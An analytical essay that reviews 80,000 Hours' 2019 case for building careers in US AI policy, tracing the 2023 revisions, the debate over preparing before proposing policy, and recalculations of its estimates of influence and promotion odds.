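# The case for building expertise in US AI policy: the career advice of 2019 and how it held up

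## What the 2019 advice said, and to whom

In January 2019, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice, published "The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy" by Niel Bowerman, its in-house specialist on AI policy careers. Bowerman argued that a significant number of people should prepare to work on US policy towards the long-term effects of artificial intelligence. In a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, 80,000 Hours wrote that there was room for hundreds.

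Bowerman advised these people to take jobs where they could learn the subject and gain career capital, and which "may one day" let them work on the parts of AI policy that matter most. Career capital means the skills, knowledge, credentials, contacts and reputation that help a person achieve more in later jobs. Under this approach, which we will call the patient strategy, people would spend years gathering career capital in government and think tanks before trying to change AI policy.

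The forum summary argues that the US government will probably be a key actor in how companies and armies develop and use advanced AI. One of the main ways AI could go badly is a race in which developers neglect safety, and governments can encourage or prevent such a race. Good outcomes are therefore more likely if more thoughtful people in government understand AI and care about its long-term effects. A person who takes this path may well achieve little, but in some scenarios the work would be "remarkably important", which is enough to justify the risk.

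The argument depends mostly on the claim about thoughtful people, which is not obviously true. In a later version of the article, 80,000 Hours conceded that it did not know how much a concern for long-term outcomes would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official.

### The organisation, its funder and its interviews

80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that asks how people can do the most good with their money and time. One speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking separates the question of how much to give from the question of how to use a set amount, such as forty hours a week or $10,000, most effectively. 80,000 Hours works on the second question as it applies to jobs. The name is a rough count of the hours in a working life.

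80,000 Hours was a small organisation with a large reach among effective altruists. In its annual review for 2018, it reported the equivalent of 12.6 full-time staff, one-on-one advice to 217 people that year, and a waiting list that 3,800 people had joined. It also cited a survey of effective altruists in which a quarter of those who first got involved in 2018 had heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. The staff thought policy careers were one of the biggest gaps in that community. They wrote that if the organisation grew as planned over the following five years, it could help build a network of more than a hundred people working on AI policy.

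Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of this kind of work. By 2023 it was also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The EA Newsletter (2019) reported in March that Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant up to then, $55 million, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. CSET later appeared on 80,000 Hours' list of places to work, so a reader could take advice from 80,000 Hours and a job at CSET while Open Philanthropy funded both. Agreement between the adviser, the funder and the think tank is therefore weaker evidence for the advice than agreement between unconnected organisations would be, though the shared funding is not evidence against it.

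Bowerman relied on conversations for evidence. The forum summary lists three senior government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several people who had advised the government from universities and nonprofits, research scientists from leading AI companies and academia, and experts from foundations. These people were well placed to explain how Washington works, but less so to judge the odds of succeeding there, since the list has no category for people who tried a government career and gave up. Hardly anyone had yet gone into government because of advanced AI, though, so there was little record to consult.

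### Two versions of one article

80,000 Hours rewrote parts of the article and shortened its title in July 2023. Its topic archive still credits Bowerman and gives both dates. The revision, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), does not mark most of its changes, so a sentence in it may date from either 2019 or 2023.

The forum summary is the safest guide to the original. The revision keeps most of the summary's sentences with small changes, and most of those changes shift the meaning in the same direction.

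| | Forum summary, 2019 | Revision, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | long-term effects of AI | long-term effects and "potentially catastrophic risks" |
| Room for more people | "room for hundreds" | "potentially room for hundreds" |
| When the roles become useful | they "may one day" allow work on key areas | "one day" has gone |
| Odds of little impact | "a chance" | "a significant chance" |
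| Non-Americans | some of the best posts "won't be open to you" | those posts "may be much harder for you to get" |

80,000 Hours had become more worried about AI and less sure of the career. For the patient strategy, the most significant edit is the removal of "one day", because by the summer of 2023 that day seemed to have come. In what appears to be the original, excerpted by Giving Compass, a website for donors, Bowerman wrote that 80,000 Hours had not seen governments engage much with the more speculative, long-term risks. The revision replaces that sentence with quotations from President Biden and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, both from that summer, and a remark that many political leaders had expressed an interest in regulating AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* traces the change in mood to late 2022 and 2023, particularly to the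 release of ChatGPT.

In the revision, 80,000 Hours still allows for an early career spent away from AI, for instance in graduate study or an unrelated job at the Department of Defense. But it adds that, as interest in AI has grown, it may be better to build career capital directly related to AI or to emerging technology more broadly. That reason dates the advice to 2023. The change affects what a reader would do, since five years spent on general defence policy and five years spent on AI policy prepare a person differently for a decision about AI.

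Details in the text help date other parts. The list of relevant government offices includes several that opened in 2022 or later, among them the office that hands out federal subsidies for chip factories. The estimate of how much money each official oversees is older, because the budget figure behind it has risen since first publication, according to a footnote. For its current view, the page now links to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, from November 2025, where the first piece of guidance is still to prioritise career capital.

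### The race that worried them

The 2019 summary only names the danger, a "race to the bottom", and the revision explains how it would happen. Suppose two companies are both trying to build a very capable AI system. Each would rather that both spend an extra year on safety research, which aims to keep such systems under control and prevent them from causing catastrophes. But a company that spends the year alone may lose its lead, and with it most of the expected reward. Each therefore has a reason to move effort from safety to capability, whatever the other does, and both end up with a riskier system than either wanted. 80,000 Hours calls this a coordination problem, and the same reasoning applies to states.

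Beliefs, as well as facts, can drive the race. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of international security whom the article credits in a footnote, pointed out that one side's decision not to race isn't enough unless the other side believes it, and that the history of international security is full of misperceptions.

Unlike a company, a government can regulate, tax, fund safety research and negotiate with other governments. But the US military also wants a technological edge over its rivals, so the government might join the AI race itself, and 80,000 Hours warned that some kinds of government involvement could make matters worse. The article puts so much stress on judgement partly because a careless official with influence over AI policy could do more damage than an official with none.

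80,000 Hours uses "advanced AI" to mean both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and less capable systems that still go well beyond those available at the time. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Writers in this field also use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

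Policy for such systems was called long-term AI policy. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, an earlier piece for 80,000 Hours, Miles Brundage had distinguished it from short-term matters such as driverless cars and biased algorithms. Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work was long-term, and recommended short-term work largely as a way to gain experience. By February 2019 Brundage had moved to OpenAI and changed views. In episode 54 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded with two OpenAI colleagues, Brundage called the distinction "super overblown", since both kinds of problem plausibly involve the same actors and possibly the same policy steps. If that is right, a job on present-day AI is more than preparation for long-term work, and 80,000 Hours could have included the suggestion it added in 2023 from the start.

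### Where in Washington

Congress writes the laws and decides what the government may spend. Much of the detailed work happens in committees, each with its own subject. Staffers work either for a member or for a committee. Committee staff generally have more influence over legislation, which makes those jobs harder to get. 80,000 Hours listed seven House committees and nine Senate committees as likely to matter for AI. Armed Services, Judiciary, Appropriations and Intelligence appear on both lists.

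The executive branch has wide discretion in how it carries out the laws. The White House offices are closer to the president than the departments and agencies are. The Office of Management and Budget prepares the federal budget, the National Security Council coordinates foreign and military policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research and technology. Two small parts of the Department of Commerce matter a good deal for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology develops technical standards. DARPA funds speculative research for the Department of Defense, and IARPA does the same for the intelligence agencies.

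Think tanks are research organisations, mostly outside government, that write for officials and whose staff often become officials. CSET is one, and RAND, the Brookings Institution and the Center for a New American Security are older examples.

The list included so many offices that it is hard to see how anyone starting out could have picked the right one. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was difficult to predict when and where the key decisions would be made. That is an argument for building career capital that is useful in many offices, such as a reputation that leads people to ask for someone's opinion wherever the decision is made.

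The executive branch has two kinds of senior official, and the difference matters for anyone planning a long career. An administration has about 4,000 political appointees, who are chosen by the president, the vice president or the head of an agency and normally leave when the administration ends. They come from industry, universities, think tanks and the military as well as from government. Just below them is the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top layer of the civil service, with about 7,000 posts. Most of its members have worked their way up inside government, and they ordinarily stay when presidents change. The two groups overlap slightly, because appointees may fill up to a tenth of SES posts.

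80,000 Hours thought political appointees would probably have the most influence over AI policy, and that the Senior Executive Service was influential itself and could lead to an appointment. It also warned that serving under one party can hurt a person's chances under the other, so the most influential posts were also the ones a person was most likely to lose.

### The readers

The 2019 summary addresses "a thoughtful American", particularly one who attended or could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. 80,000 Hours was already reaching such people. Its 2018 review describes the audience as talented graduates aged 20 to 35, and its typical high-priority applicant for advice had studied computer science at one of the world's top twenty universities.

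Most federal roles also require US citizenship, though many think tanks and some congressional offices accept non-citizens, according to 80,000 Hours' newer guide, *AI policy in the US government*. When a forum reader asked in 2019 about the European Union, the reply was that EU policy work was probably valuable too, but that few if any of the very top AI companies were based there apart from DeepMind, which was about to leave the EU because of Brexit. British citizens might do better to work on British policy.

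The revision recommends other paths even for some Americans who fit the description. It says that anyone who can get a policy job at a leading AI company should generally take it over a similarly senior role in Washington, and perhaps move into government later. Those who can get into a top-ten computer science PhD programme should consider technical safety work. The success stories in the 2018 review fit this order of preference, and two of them involved people who had not taken government posts. One was a Harvard law student whom 80,000 Hours had steered from corporate law towards AI policy and who planned to join OpenAI. The other was Michael Page, who had left law, advised OpenAI on policy and then gone to CSET.

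The other reason for pointing people towards government is that it has room for more of them. A later 80,000 Hours profile, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, describes AI policy research as a tiny field that until recently was very hard to enter for anyone who could not quickly become one of its top thirty or so people. It says that policy posts, by contrast, "could absorb hundreds".

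Most of those hundreds would start young. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours said it might be overrating junior people. It appealed most to readers under 30, and many observers had told it that senior people were scarcer. The patient strategy addresses that worry only if the juniors have time to become senior. In the same later profile, newcomers spend their first few years learning the issues, meeting people and finding out how government works before they make specific proposals.

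## Why the advice was to prepare before proposing policy

80,000 Hours told newcomers to learn before proposing anything because hardly anyone who worried about advanced AI was sure what to propose. Its later profile of AI policy work warned that people can easily make things worse by accident in such a complicated area. The fullest argument for waiting came before the 2019 article, in Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn argued that most people who wanted to help with AI policy could not yet do so directly, and that they should get into influential positions and be ready to act when the right policies became clear.

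Flynn was then the main recruiter and the AI strategy programme manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's survival. In that job, Flynn had seen many talented people for whom the field had no work yet.

### Flynn's argument

The argument for preparing first was that good policy for advanced AI depends on questions that were largely unanswered, such as how arms races start and whether one actor or several will control the most powerful systems. In 2017 these questions were so tangled that researchers could not study them by ordinary methods. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for sorting out a subject whose core concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined. The term caught on well enough to get its own entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disentanglement research*.

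Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example that AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial technology did, or might jump from roughly its present level to better than humans at nearly everything. A policy that helps in one case may be useless in the other, and nobody had a good list of the plausible cases to check policies against. Flynn, who admitted to having tried and failed at this kind of work, thought that very few people could do it and that it was hard to tell in advance who they were.

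Without answers, most policy proposals were guesses. Flynn did not think anyone knew whether intellectual property law should be tighter or looser for machine learning, or whether there should be a national AI lab or strict liability for AI accidents. Only three recommendations to governments seemed robust: fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid arms races. A tentative fourth was to fund joint research projects between governments in neutral countries. Even these left open what an official should do. Miles Brundage pointed out in a comment on the draft that there are many ways to avoid an arms race, and that a big new international project might leak information and politicise the issue.

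A wrong guess would also be hard to reverse. Flynn observed that it is difficult to pass a law exactly opposite to one you recently lobbied for, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. If a step is hard to reverse and better information is coming, waiting has value, even when the step looks slightly better than doing nothing. Flynn therefore wanted people to wait until they understood the overall picture and then push hard.

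Flynn expected that once researchers had made progress, a great deal of work would open up at once in government, companies and nonprofits. Depending on how fast AI developed, there might be only "a very narrow window of time" to do it. Influence takes years to acquire, so people had to start before they knew what they would use it for. Flynn recommended that they go to graduate school, build career capital and especially seek positions of influence in the US federal government, even if their chance of getting one was low. Flynn also advised them to stay close to the effective altruism community, so they would hear when a direction had emerged.

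The post is now labelled "(No longer endorsed)". Flynn gave no reason there or in any comment on the forum's list, *All of carrickflynn's Comments + Replies*. Three years after publication, a reader asked for an update on disentanglement research and got no answer. Flynn's own career stayed close to the advice. According to a short Brookings profile, *Carrick Flynn*, Flynn was founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and later a research fellow at CSET. The label might mean that Flynn came to reject the argument, or only that the post's description of the field in 2017, including its job adverts, had gone out of date.

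### The same doubt at Open Philanthropy

In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who headed Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, started from the same difficulty in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He could not tell whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it, for example by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He was also unsure whether speeding up AI would help, through economic growth and friendlier politics, or hurt, by leaving less time to work on safety.

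Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether success would be good or bad, rather than about whether success is possible. A footnote illustrates its effect on a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 per unit, although the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt.

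If the possible benefit and harm are the same size *B* and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the expected value is (*p* − *q*) × *B*. When *p* and *q* are equal, the expected value is zero, however large *B* is. The case for AI policy careers relies on enormous stakes, which can make up for a large chance of achieving nothing, but not for not knowing whether a policy would help or do harm.

Open Philanthropy therefore funded research on which goals were worth pursuing, work on a few goals it had come to trust, advice for governments, and support for people, including scholarships and career advice. It lists grants to 80,000 Hours in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The thinkers behind the patient strategy also knew one another. Flynn thanked Muehlhauser, Brundage, Allan Dafoe and Michael Page for comments on the 2017 draft. So Flynn, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours were far from independent in recommending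 preparation.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, gave the same advice for a somewhat different reason. Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", and drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, and the quirks of the few people involved. The most serious plan needed the technical brilliance of Robert Oppenheimer and others, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that most of the useful work beforehand is building competence and credibility, so that experts are in a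 position to make a plan when the time comes.

Flynn expected researchers to work out which policies were needed and people in government to carry them out. Dafoe expected experts to work out the policies late, once they could see the situation. Flynn's approach fails if the research doesn't arrive in time. Dafoe's can still work in that case, but it requires much more of the people in the relevant jobs.

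### Whether the questions cleared up in time

By April 2023 the policy questions had become a little clearer. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that much had changed and listed a dozen measures that would probably reduce the risk. They included licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety tests, and clearer liability for harm, a problem to which Flynn had seen no good answer in 2017. Muehlhauser was an unpaid board member of the AI company Anthropic, held no shares in it, and presented the list as personal opinion.

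As far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had worked out any of the ideas in enough detail for a government to adopt immediately, and any of them might do harm. Even funding safety research, a long-standing favourite, carried this risk, because badly targeted money could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what researchers can do to control them.

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, before the merits of such controls were clear. Six months later, Muehlhauser still saw both pros and cons in them. In its 2023 guide to AI governance careers, 80,000 Hours wrote that there was still a lot of uncertainty about the best strategies, though parts of the field might be "coalescing around some ideas".

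Confidence grew after that. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen looked back on Open Philanthropy's early doubts and wrote that governments now have many policy levers they "can and should use right now", though experts still disagreed about the effects. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours suggested that readers choose the issue that seemed most important and work back to the policy tools for it, whereas the earlier advice had been to wait until the picture was clear.

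### Whether officials would recognise the right policy

Answers are useful only if people in government can tell the good ones from the bad, which can be hard. In the spring of 2022, Muehlhauser weakly favoured subsidies for chip factories, but a year later weakly expected them to do more harm than good, because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. Muehlhauser added that more analysis could reverse the judgement again. If an official who had prepared for years had helped with the subsidies in 2022, one of the field's best-informed people would have considered that help mildly good at the time and mildly bad a year later. More contacts or a better job title would not have settled whether the official should help.

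Ordinary policy experience might even mislead. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and antitrust law might be bad in the case of AI, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. If the normal rules of thumb fail in this way, someone who has spent ten years absorbing them in Washington is poorly placed to notice. Flynn recommended that officials keep in touch with the researchers, but the officials' judgement would then be only about as good as the researchers'.

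Open Philanthropy's 2020 account includes a more encouraging case, though only as an example of how much good technology policy can do. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, Ash Carter and others wrote a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar scheme, and stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with them. By Nunn's account, the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. The programme that followed had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The staff could recognise a good proposal because they had been working on the problem, and because somebody had written the analysis before they needed it. The patient strategy would supply staff like these, but it is much vaguer about who would write the study.

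### Learning institutions from the inside

In a comment on Flynn's post, one reader with experience of the medical establishment argued that Flynn had the wrong idea of how people come to understand governments and companies. If ten smart effective altruists theorised about medicine, the reader wrote, they would produce nonsense that a veteran could refute in minutes, and AI strategy depends on organisations at least as complicated. The reader suggested that perhaps AI strategy needed people with high-level experience of those organisations. Since such people were scarce, others should gain that experience by working in them on less important issues.

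This objection supports Flynn's practical advice to enter government early but weakens the reasoning behind it. In Flynn's sequence, the research comes first, and the people in government mostly wait for instructions. If the commenter is right, those people can supply knowledge that the research lacks, and the research can't get far until they have worked in government for a while. Flynn partly allowed for this by listing experience in policy, diplomacy and defence among the kinds of expertise that strategy research needed.

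The difference affects which job to take. Someone building a reserve of influence wants the most prestigious post available, on any subject, but someone trying to learn how the government will handle AI would do better in an office that already handles something similar, and should try out small proposals to see what happens to them. Another commenter, who doubted that the research bottleneck would ever clear, made a similar suggestion to "start iterating and create feedback loops" instead of waiting. This commenter thought policy mistakes were at least somewhat easier to correct than mistakes in the design of an advanced AI.

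### Who writes the early rules

A longer comment, from a reader who claimed an inside view of policymaking, challenged the argument from irreversible mistakes on the grounds that governments were already acting on AI. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and Washington think tanks were hiring. The commenter argued that if AI strategists made no recommendations, people less concerned with rigour would make them, get their policies adopted and gain a reputation that brought more influence later. Early movers could also shape whether officials first thought of AI as a matter of safety or of military advantage.

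The comment's objection rests on Flynn's own premise. If early laws are hard to undo, that applies to other people's laws as well as one's own. If Congress is going to pass a law on AI liability this year regardless, staying silent because the right answer is unclear doesn't keep the question open. Waiting protects against irreversible mistakes only when there would otherwise be no decision, or when one's own proposal is no better than what others would put in its place.

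Flynn's side can fairly reply that speaking up can itself prompt a decision. Flynn had heard a tentative argument that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be a mistake, and attention is hard to withdraw. The commenter favoured making reversible mistakes early, when they do less harm and people can learn from them, but conceded that people may not know which mistakes are reversible. In its current guide to government work, 80,000 Hours adds that people can do lasting damage by tying AI safety to one political camp or by giving the impression that somebody has the risks under control when nobody does.

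The strength of the reply depends on the date. In January 2019, when 80,000 Hours had seen little government interest in long-term risks, staying silent often did leave the question open. By late 2022, export controls were in force, so silence no longer left the question of chips open. Even in 2019, though, the risk of irreversible mistakes was a stronger reason to avoid passing laws than to avoid publishing proposals. 80,000 Hours now notes that a misguided think tank report is much easier to correct than a harmful policy. The 2017 commenter had seen an advantage in publishing, because research rarely becomes policy overnight and critics have time to find an idea's faults before anyone votes on it.

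## The estimate that a government career was worth the gamble

Years of preparation make sense only if they have a reasonable chance of leading to an influential job. 80,000 Hours tried to estimate that chance and how much influence such a job brings. Its case consisted of four claims: the US government will greatly affect how AI turns out, one person can make a difference inside it, few people there understand advanced AI, and the career is a good one even if the AI part comes to nothing.

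If the government turns out not to matter, or if one person can't influence it, the benefit from working on AI policy is close to zero, however scarce the expertise is. The career would still be valuable for other purposes in either case. 80,000 Hours put numbers on several steps of the argument but never multiplied them together to get a total.

The claim about the government relied mostly on its size and powers. The federal budget was about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies, and the Department of Defense employed almost 3 million people. So the government could shape AI if it chose to, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged in 2023 that it was still uncertain whether it would.

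80,000 Hours used some stories and a calculation as evidence of how much influence individuals have. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it interviewed could describe having done a lot of good, such as by starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and concluded only that such officials feel they can sometimes have a large influence. The officials also said they had done good more often by stopping harmful policies than by starting good ones. 80,000 Hours found this encouraging, because someone who never gets the chance to start anything may still be useful.

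### Dollars per official

The calculation divides the federal discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level of seniority. The article's text puts that budget at $1.2 trillion, but the results in its table follow from $1.7 trillion, which a footnote gives as the 2022 figure.

| Group | People | Article's figure per person | From $1.7 trillion | From $1.2 trillion |
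|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $739,000 | $522,000 |
| Employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| SES members and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $425 million | $300 million |

80,000 Hours evidently updated the table but left the old number in the sentence above it. A difference of about 40% hardly matters in an estimate this rough. The double counting does matter, because the table divides up the same money in every row. If 4,000 appointees control $425 million each, they control the whole $1.7 trillion, leaving nothing for the career members of the SES below them. Yet the table also gives those SES members $142 million each, and an office clerk $700,000.

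80,000 Hours admitted this and called the method "more of an upper bound". It also guessed that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior people. But the method can't understate the influence of appointees as a group, since it already attributes the entire budget to them, only that of the few at the very top, such as cabinet secretaries, who have far more influence than the average appointee.

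80,000 Hours' *Reasoning about influence in politics* (2014) introduces an argument for dividing influence equally: if 100 politicians have one vote each, each has about 1% of their total impact, however complicated the bargaining between them. This is a reasonable approximation for a parliament or a company board. It fits a federal department much less well, because a department is a hierarchy and Congress has already decided what most of its money is for.

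An older British estimate was more careful than the American table, which includes no discount for how little of a budget anyone can redirect. 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* starts from £720 billion of public spending but treats only a sixteenth of it as open to influence by MPs and ministers, because voters, civil servants and others also affect how the money is used. It then multiplies the result by between a twentieth and a half, since politicians have to bargain with one another and can rarely aim their influence at one specific goal. The same discounts would shrink the $142 million to between about $440,000 and $4.4 million a year. Those fractions were judgement calls about a different country, and 80,000 Hours thought the British estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

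Dollars are a poor measure of influence over AI because, as 80,000 Hours pointed out, negotiating an agreement to avoid a race would cost the government very little. Its better argument for government jobs, which doesn't depend on the table, is that many people want the pay and freedom of industry more than influence, so a government post should be easier to get than an equally influential post elsewhere. That may hold for the civil service, but 80,000 Hours called the shortcut to appointed posts through think tanks and universities "extremely competitive".

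### The chance of a senior post

80,000 Hours wrote that a person can expect to spend 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service (SES), on a very simple model in which only Washington employees rise into it. But the article's own head counts, about 7,000 SES posts and 370,000 Washington employees, give a share of 1.9%. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, publishes an exact count. Its *Senior Executive Service Fiscal Year 2014*, which covers the years to 2018, gives 7,847 members for 2018, which raises the share only to 2.1%.

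80,000 Hours did not publish its derivation, but it most likely used a different count of Washington employees. The 370,000 must include suburbs in Maryland and Virginia, because the District of Columbia has only 147,590 federal employees, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Beyond the Capital*. Dividing the number of SES members by 147,590 gives about 5%, close enough to suggest that 80,000 Hours counted only people who work in the city. If so, it was wrong to include every SES post, since some are outside the city, such as those at the Pentagon in Virginia.

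The mistake matters less than it seems to, because the average share of a career spent in the SES is lower than the chance of ever getting in. According to OPM, 882 people left the SES in 2018, about one in nine, which implies an average stay of roughly nine years. If a career lasts 40 years, someone who gets into the SES spends 22% of it there, so an average share of 2% across all employees means that about 9% of them get in. Later in the article, 80,000 Hours assumes a chance of 10%, which is close to this corrected figure. A 6% share would have implied a chance of more than 25%.

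Personnel records offer a check on this. An online statistical study used a tenth of OPM's employee data for 1988 to 2011. Its sample, described in *Chapter 2 Data*, consists of white-collar career employees who started between 1978 and 1997 and served at least 15 years, excluding those on the main pay scale who were still in the lower grades after ten years. Of the 27,932 people on that pay scale, 482 (1.7%) rose into the SES, according to *Chapter 4 Exploratory Data Analysis (EDA)*. If all 482 had come from the fifth of federal employees who work in or around Washington, the rate there would have been about 9%.

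So 10% looks generous for an ordinary entrant, but not absurd. Some of the later starters may have joined the SES after 2011, which would raise the rate, but the study leaves out everyone who quit within 15 years, which inflates it. The career SES has also shrunk since then, by 30% in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*.

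80,000 Hours was writing for well-qualified readers, and qualifications make a difference in these records. The nationwide rate was 2.3% for people with a master's degree, 3.1% for those with a doctorate and 4.8% for those with a professional degree, a category that includes law. Among people who had reached the top grade by their tenth year, it was 15.7%. 80,000 Hours repeated, without data, the common view in Washington that Yale and Harvard law graduates are more likely to rise. The study doesn't separate law schools, but its figures are consistent with that view.

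### From twenty posts to two hundred people

80,000 Hours used the 10% estimate to work out how many people should follow its advice. It expected at least 20 senior offices to be involved in policy on advanced AI and wanted each to have someone who understood the subject. If one entrant in ten reaches a senior post, that takes 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 entrants. At the 4.8% rate for professional degrees, it would take about 420, and at the overall rate of 1.7%, nearly 1,200.

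The division also assumes that everyone who reaches a senior post will hold one when it matters. If twenty people each spend nine years of a 40-year career in the SES, they fill four or five posts at any moment, on average. If all 200 joined the government at about the same time, more of them would be senior together, but not necessarily in the right 20 offices. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours conceded that very few of the 4,000 appointed posts would be at all relevant to AI. But the SES records leave out people who enter government near the top as appointees, as some did between 2021 and 2023. The chance of reaching a senior post of any kind is therefore higher than the chance of reaching the SES.

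The number also depends on how scarce suitable people are. At every national security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours attended, speakers complained about the government's lack of AI expertise. Foreign Policy for America's *The Government Can ‘Get It Right’ on AI* (2023) puts the combined staff of the main federal technology offices at only around 400 people. But 80,000 Hours recognised that much of the demand was probably for engineers rather than policy staff.

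A shortage of experts doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of applicants. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists at salaries competitive with industry would cost too much, and that existing pay ceilings probably rule it out. People who will accept government pay are easier to find. In 2026, more than 3,700 people applied for one policy fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. They may not all have been qualified, but if a good candidate would have taken the post anyway, the person who takes it adds only the difference between their impact and that candidate's. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that extra people would have less impact as more entered, but thought the field was still a long way from that point.

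### Odds borrowed from Congress

As further evidence that its readers could reach powerful positions, 80,000 Hours cited its own estimate that Harvard and Yale law graduates who try to enter Congress have between a 1 in 8 and a 1 in 12 chance of succeeding. *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (80,000 Hours, 2015) derives the estimate for Harvard only.

Harvard Law School had 18 alumni in Congress and about 20,000 graduates aged 40 to 75, or one member for every 1,100 graduates. Members serve 12 years on average, so the seats turn over about three times during those 35 years, and a graduate's chance of ever serving is about 1 in 375. Contacts at the school guessed that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 students would seriously consider running. If every winner comes from that group, a student in it has a 30 to 50 in 375 chance of serving, or roughly 1 in 12 to 1 in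 8.

The result depends heavily on the contacts' guess, and the final range reflects only that guess. For Yale, Georgetown and Texas, the 2015 article says only that the numbers are within a factor of two, which could mean 1 in 4 to 1 in 24. The later AI article puts Yale in the same range as Harvard. The corresponding figure for congressional staffers, 1 in 40, rests on the author's own guess that one staffer in eight hopes to be elected.

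Even if the odds are right, they are averages over very different people. The 2015 article suggests that a few graduates of these schools have a very high chance and most have almost none. The odds are also for getting into Congress, where half of the members had served in a state or territorial legislature, a route that 80,000 Hours did not recommend for AI policy. The figures do support the more modest claim that a small, identifiable group reaches high office far more often than the rest of the population.

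### What else has to go right

A senior post is only one of the things a person would need. 80,000 Hours listed these conditions for an outsized impact on AI:

- The person is in the right place at the right time.
- The person has the foresight to take the right actions, and the right expertise, which is hard to predict in advance.
- AI has major potential downsides or upsides.
- The coordination problems are "solvable, but not too solvable".
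- There are turning points, or other ways in which early choices constrain later ones.

To be in the right place, a person must guess which office will win the disputes over who handles AI, or get lucky. Being there at the right time is even harder for anyone who rises through the civil service, where promotion into the Senior Executive Service has taken around 22 years on average.

The condition on coordination reflects the mixed history of international agreements. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, sharply cut emissions of gases that destroy the ozone layer, while three decades of climate talks have not stopped carbon emissions from rising. Replacing the ozone-destroying gases was far cheaper than cutting carbon emissions. Coordinating on AI could be easier than on carbon if only a few countries or companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, or harder because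 being ahead is worth so much. One more official makes a difference only if agreement is possible but difficult, because countries would reach an easy agreement anyway.

80,000 Hours used "turning point" to mean what political scientists call a critical juncture, a moment when a choice sets the path for a long time afterwards. Ben Garfinkel suggested several for AI, including a brief, unrepeated chance to build a better coordinated international order, and the entrenchment of a totalitarian government. But there may be no such moment if AI develops gradually, and even if there is one, it may be impossible to steer. 80,000 Hours gave the example of the Industrial Revolution, when a smart, motivated person would probably have struggled to know how to make it go better in the long run.

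It seemed unlikely to 80,000 Hours that all the conditions would hold together, so it expected the median person in AI policy to have little social impact. Some illustrative numbers show why. Take its own figure of 1 in 10 for reaching a senior post. Suppose that the post has a 1 in 4 chance of being in an office that decides on AI, and that there is a 1 in 2 chance for each of three other things: that the person is there when the decision comes, that the decision is a turning point which policy can affect, and that the person judges correctly what to do. Then the chance of success is

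1/10 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/320.

Out of 320 people, 319 would have no effect of this kind. The median person would have none even if the numbers were quite different, because five independent conditions are more likely than not to all hold only if each has a chance of about 87% or higher. In reality the conditions are not independent. For example, someone with good judgement is more likely to predict which office will matter, so the true chance of meeting all five could be well above the product of the five chances. A person can also do useful work without affecting a turning point.

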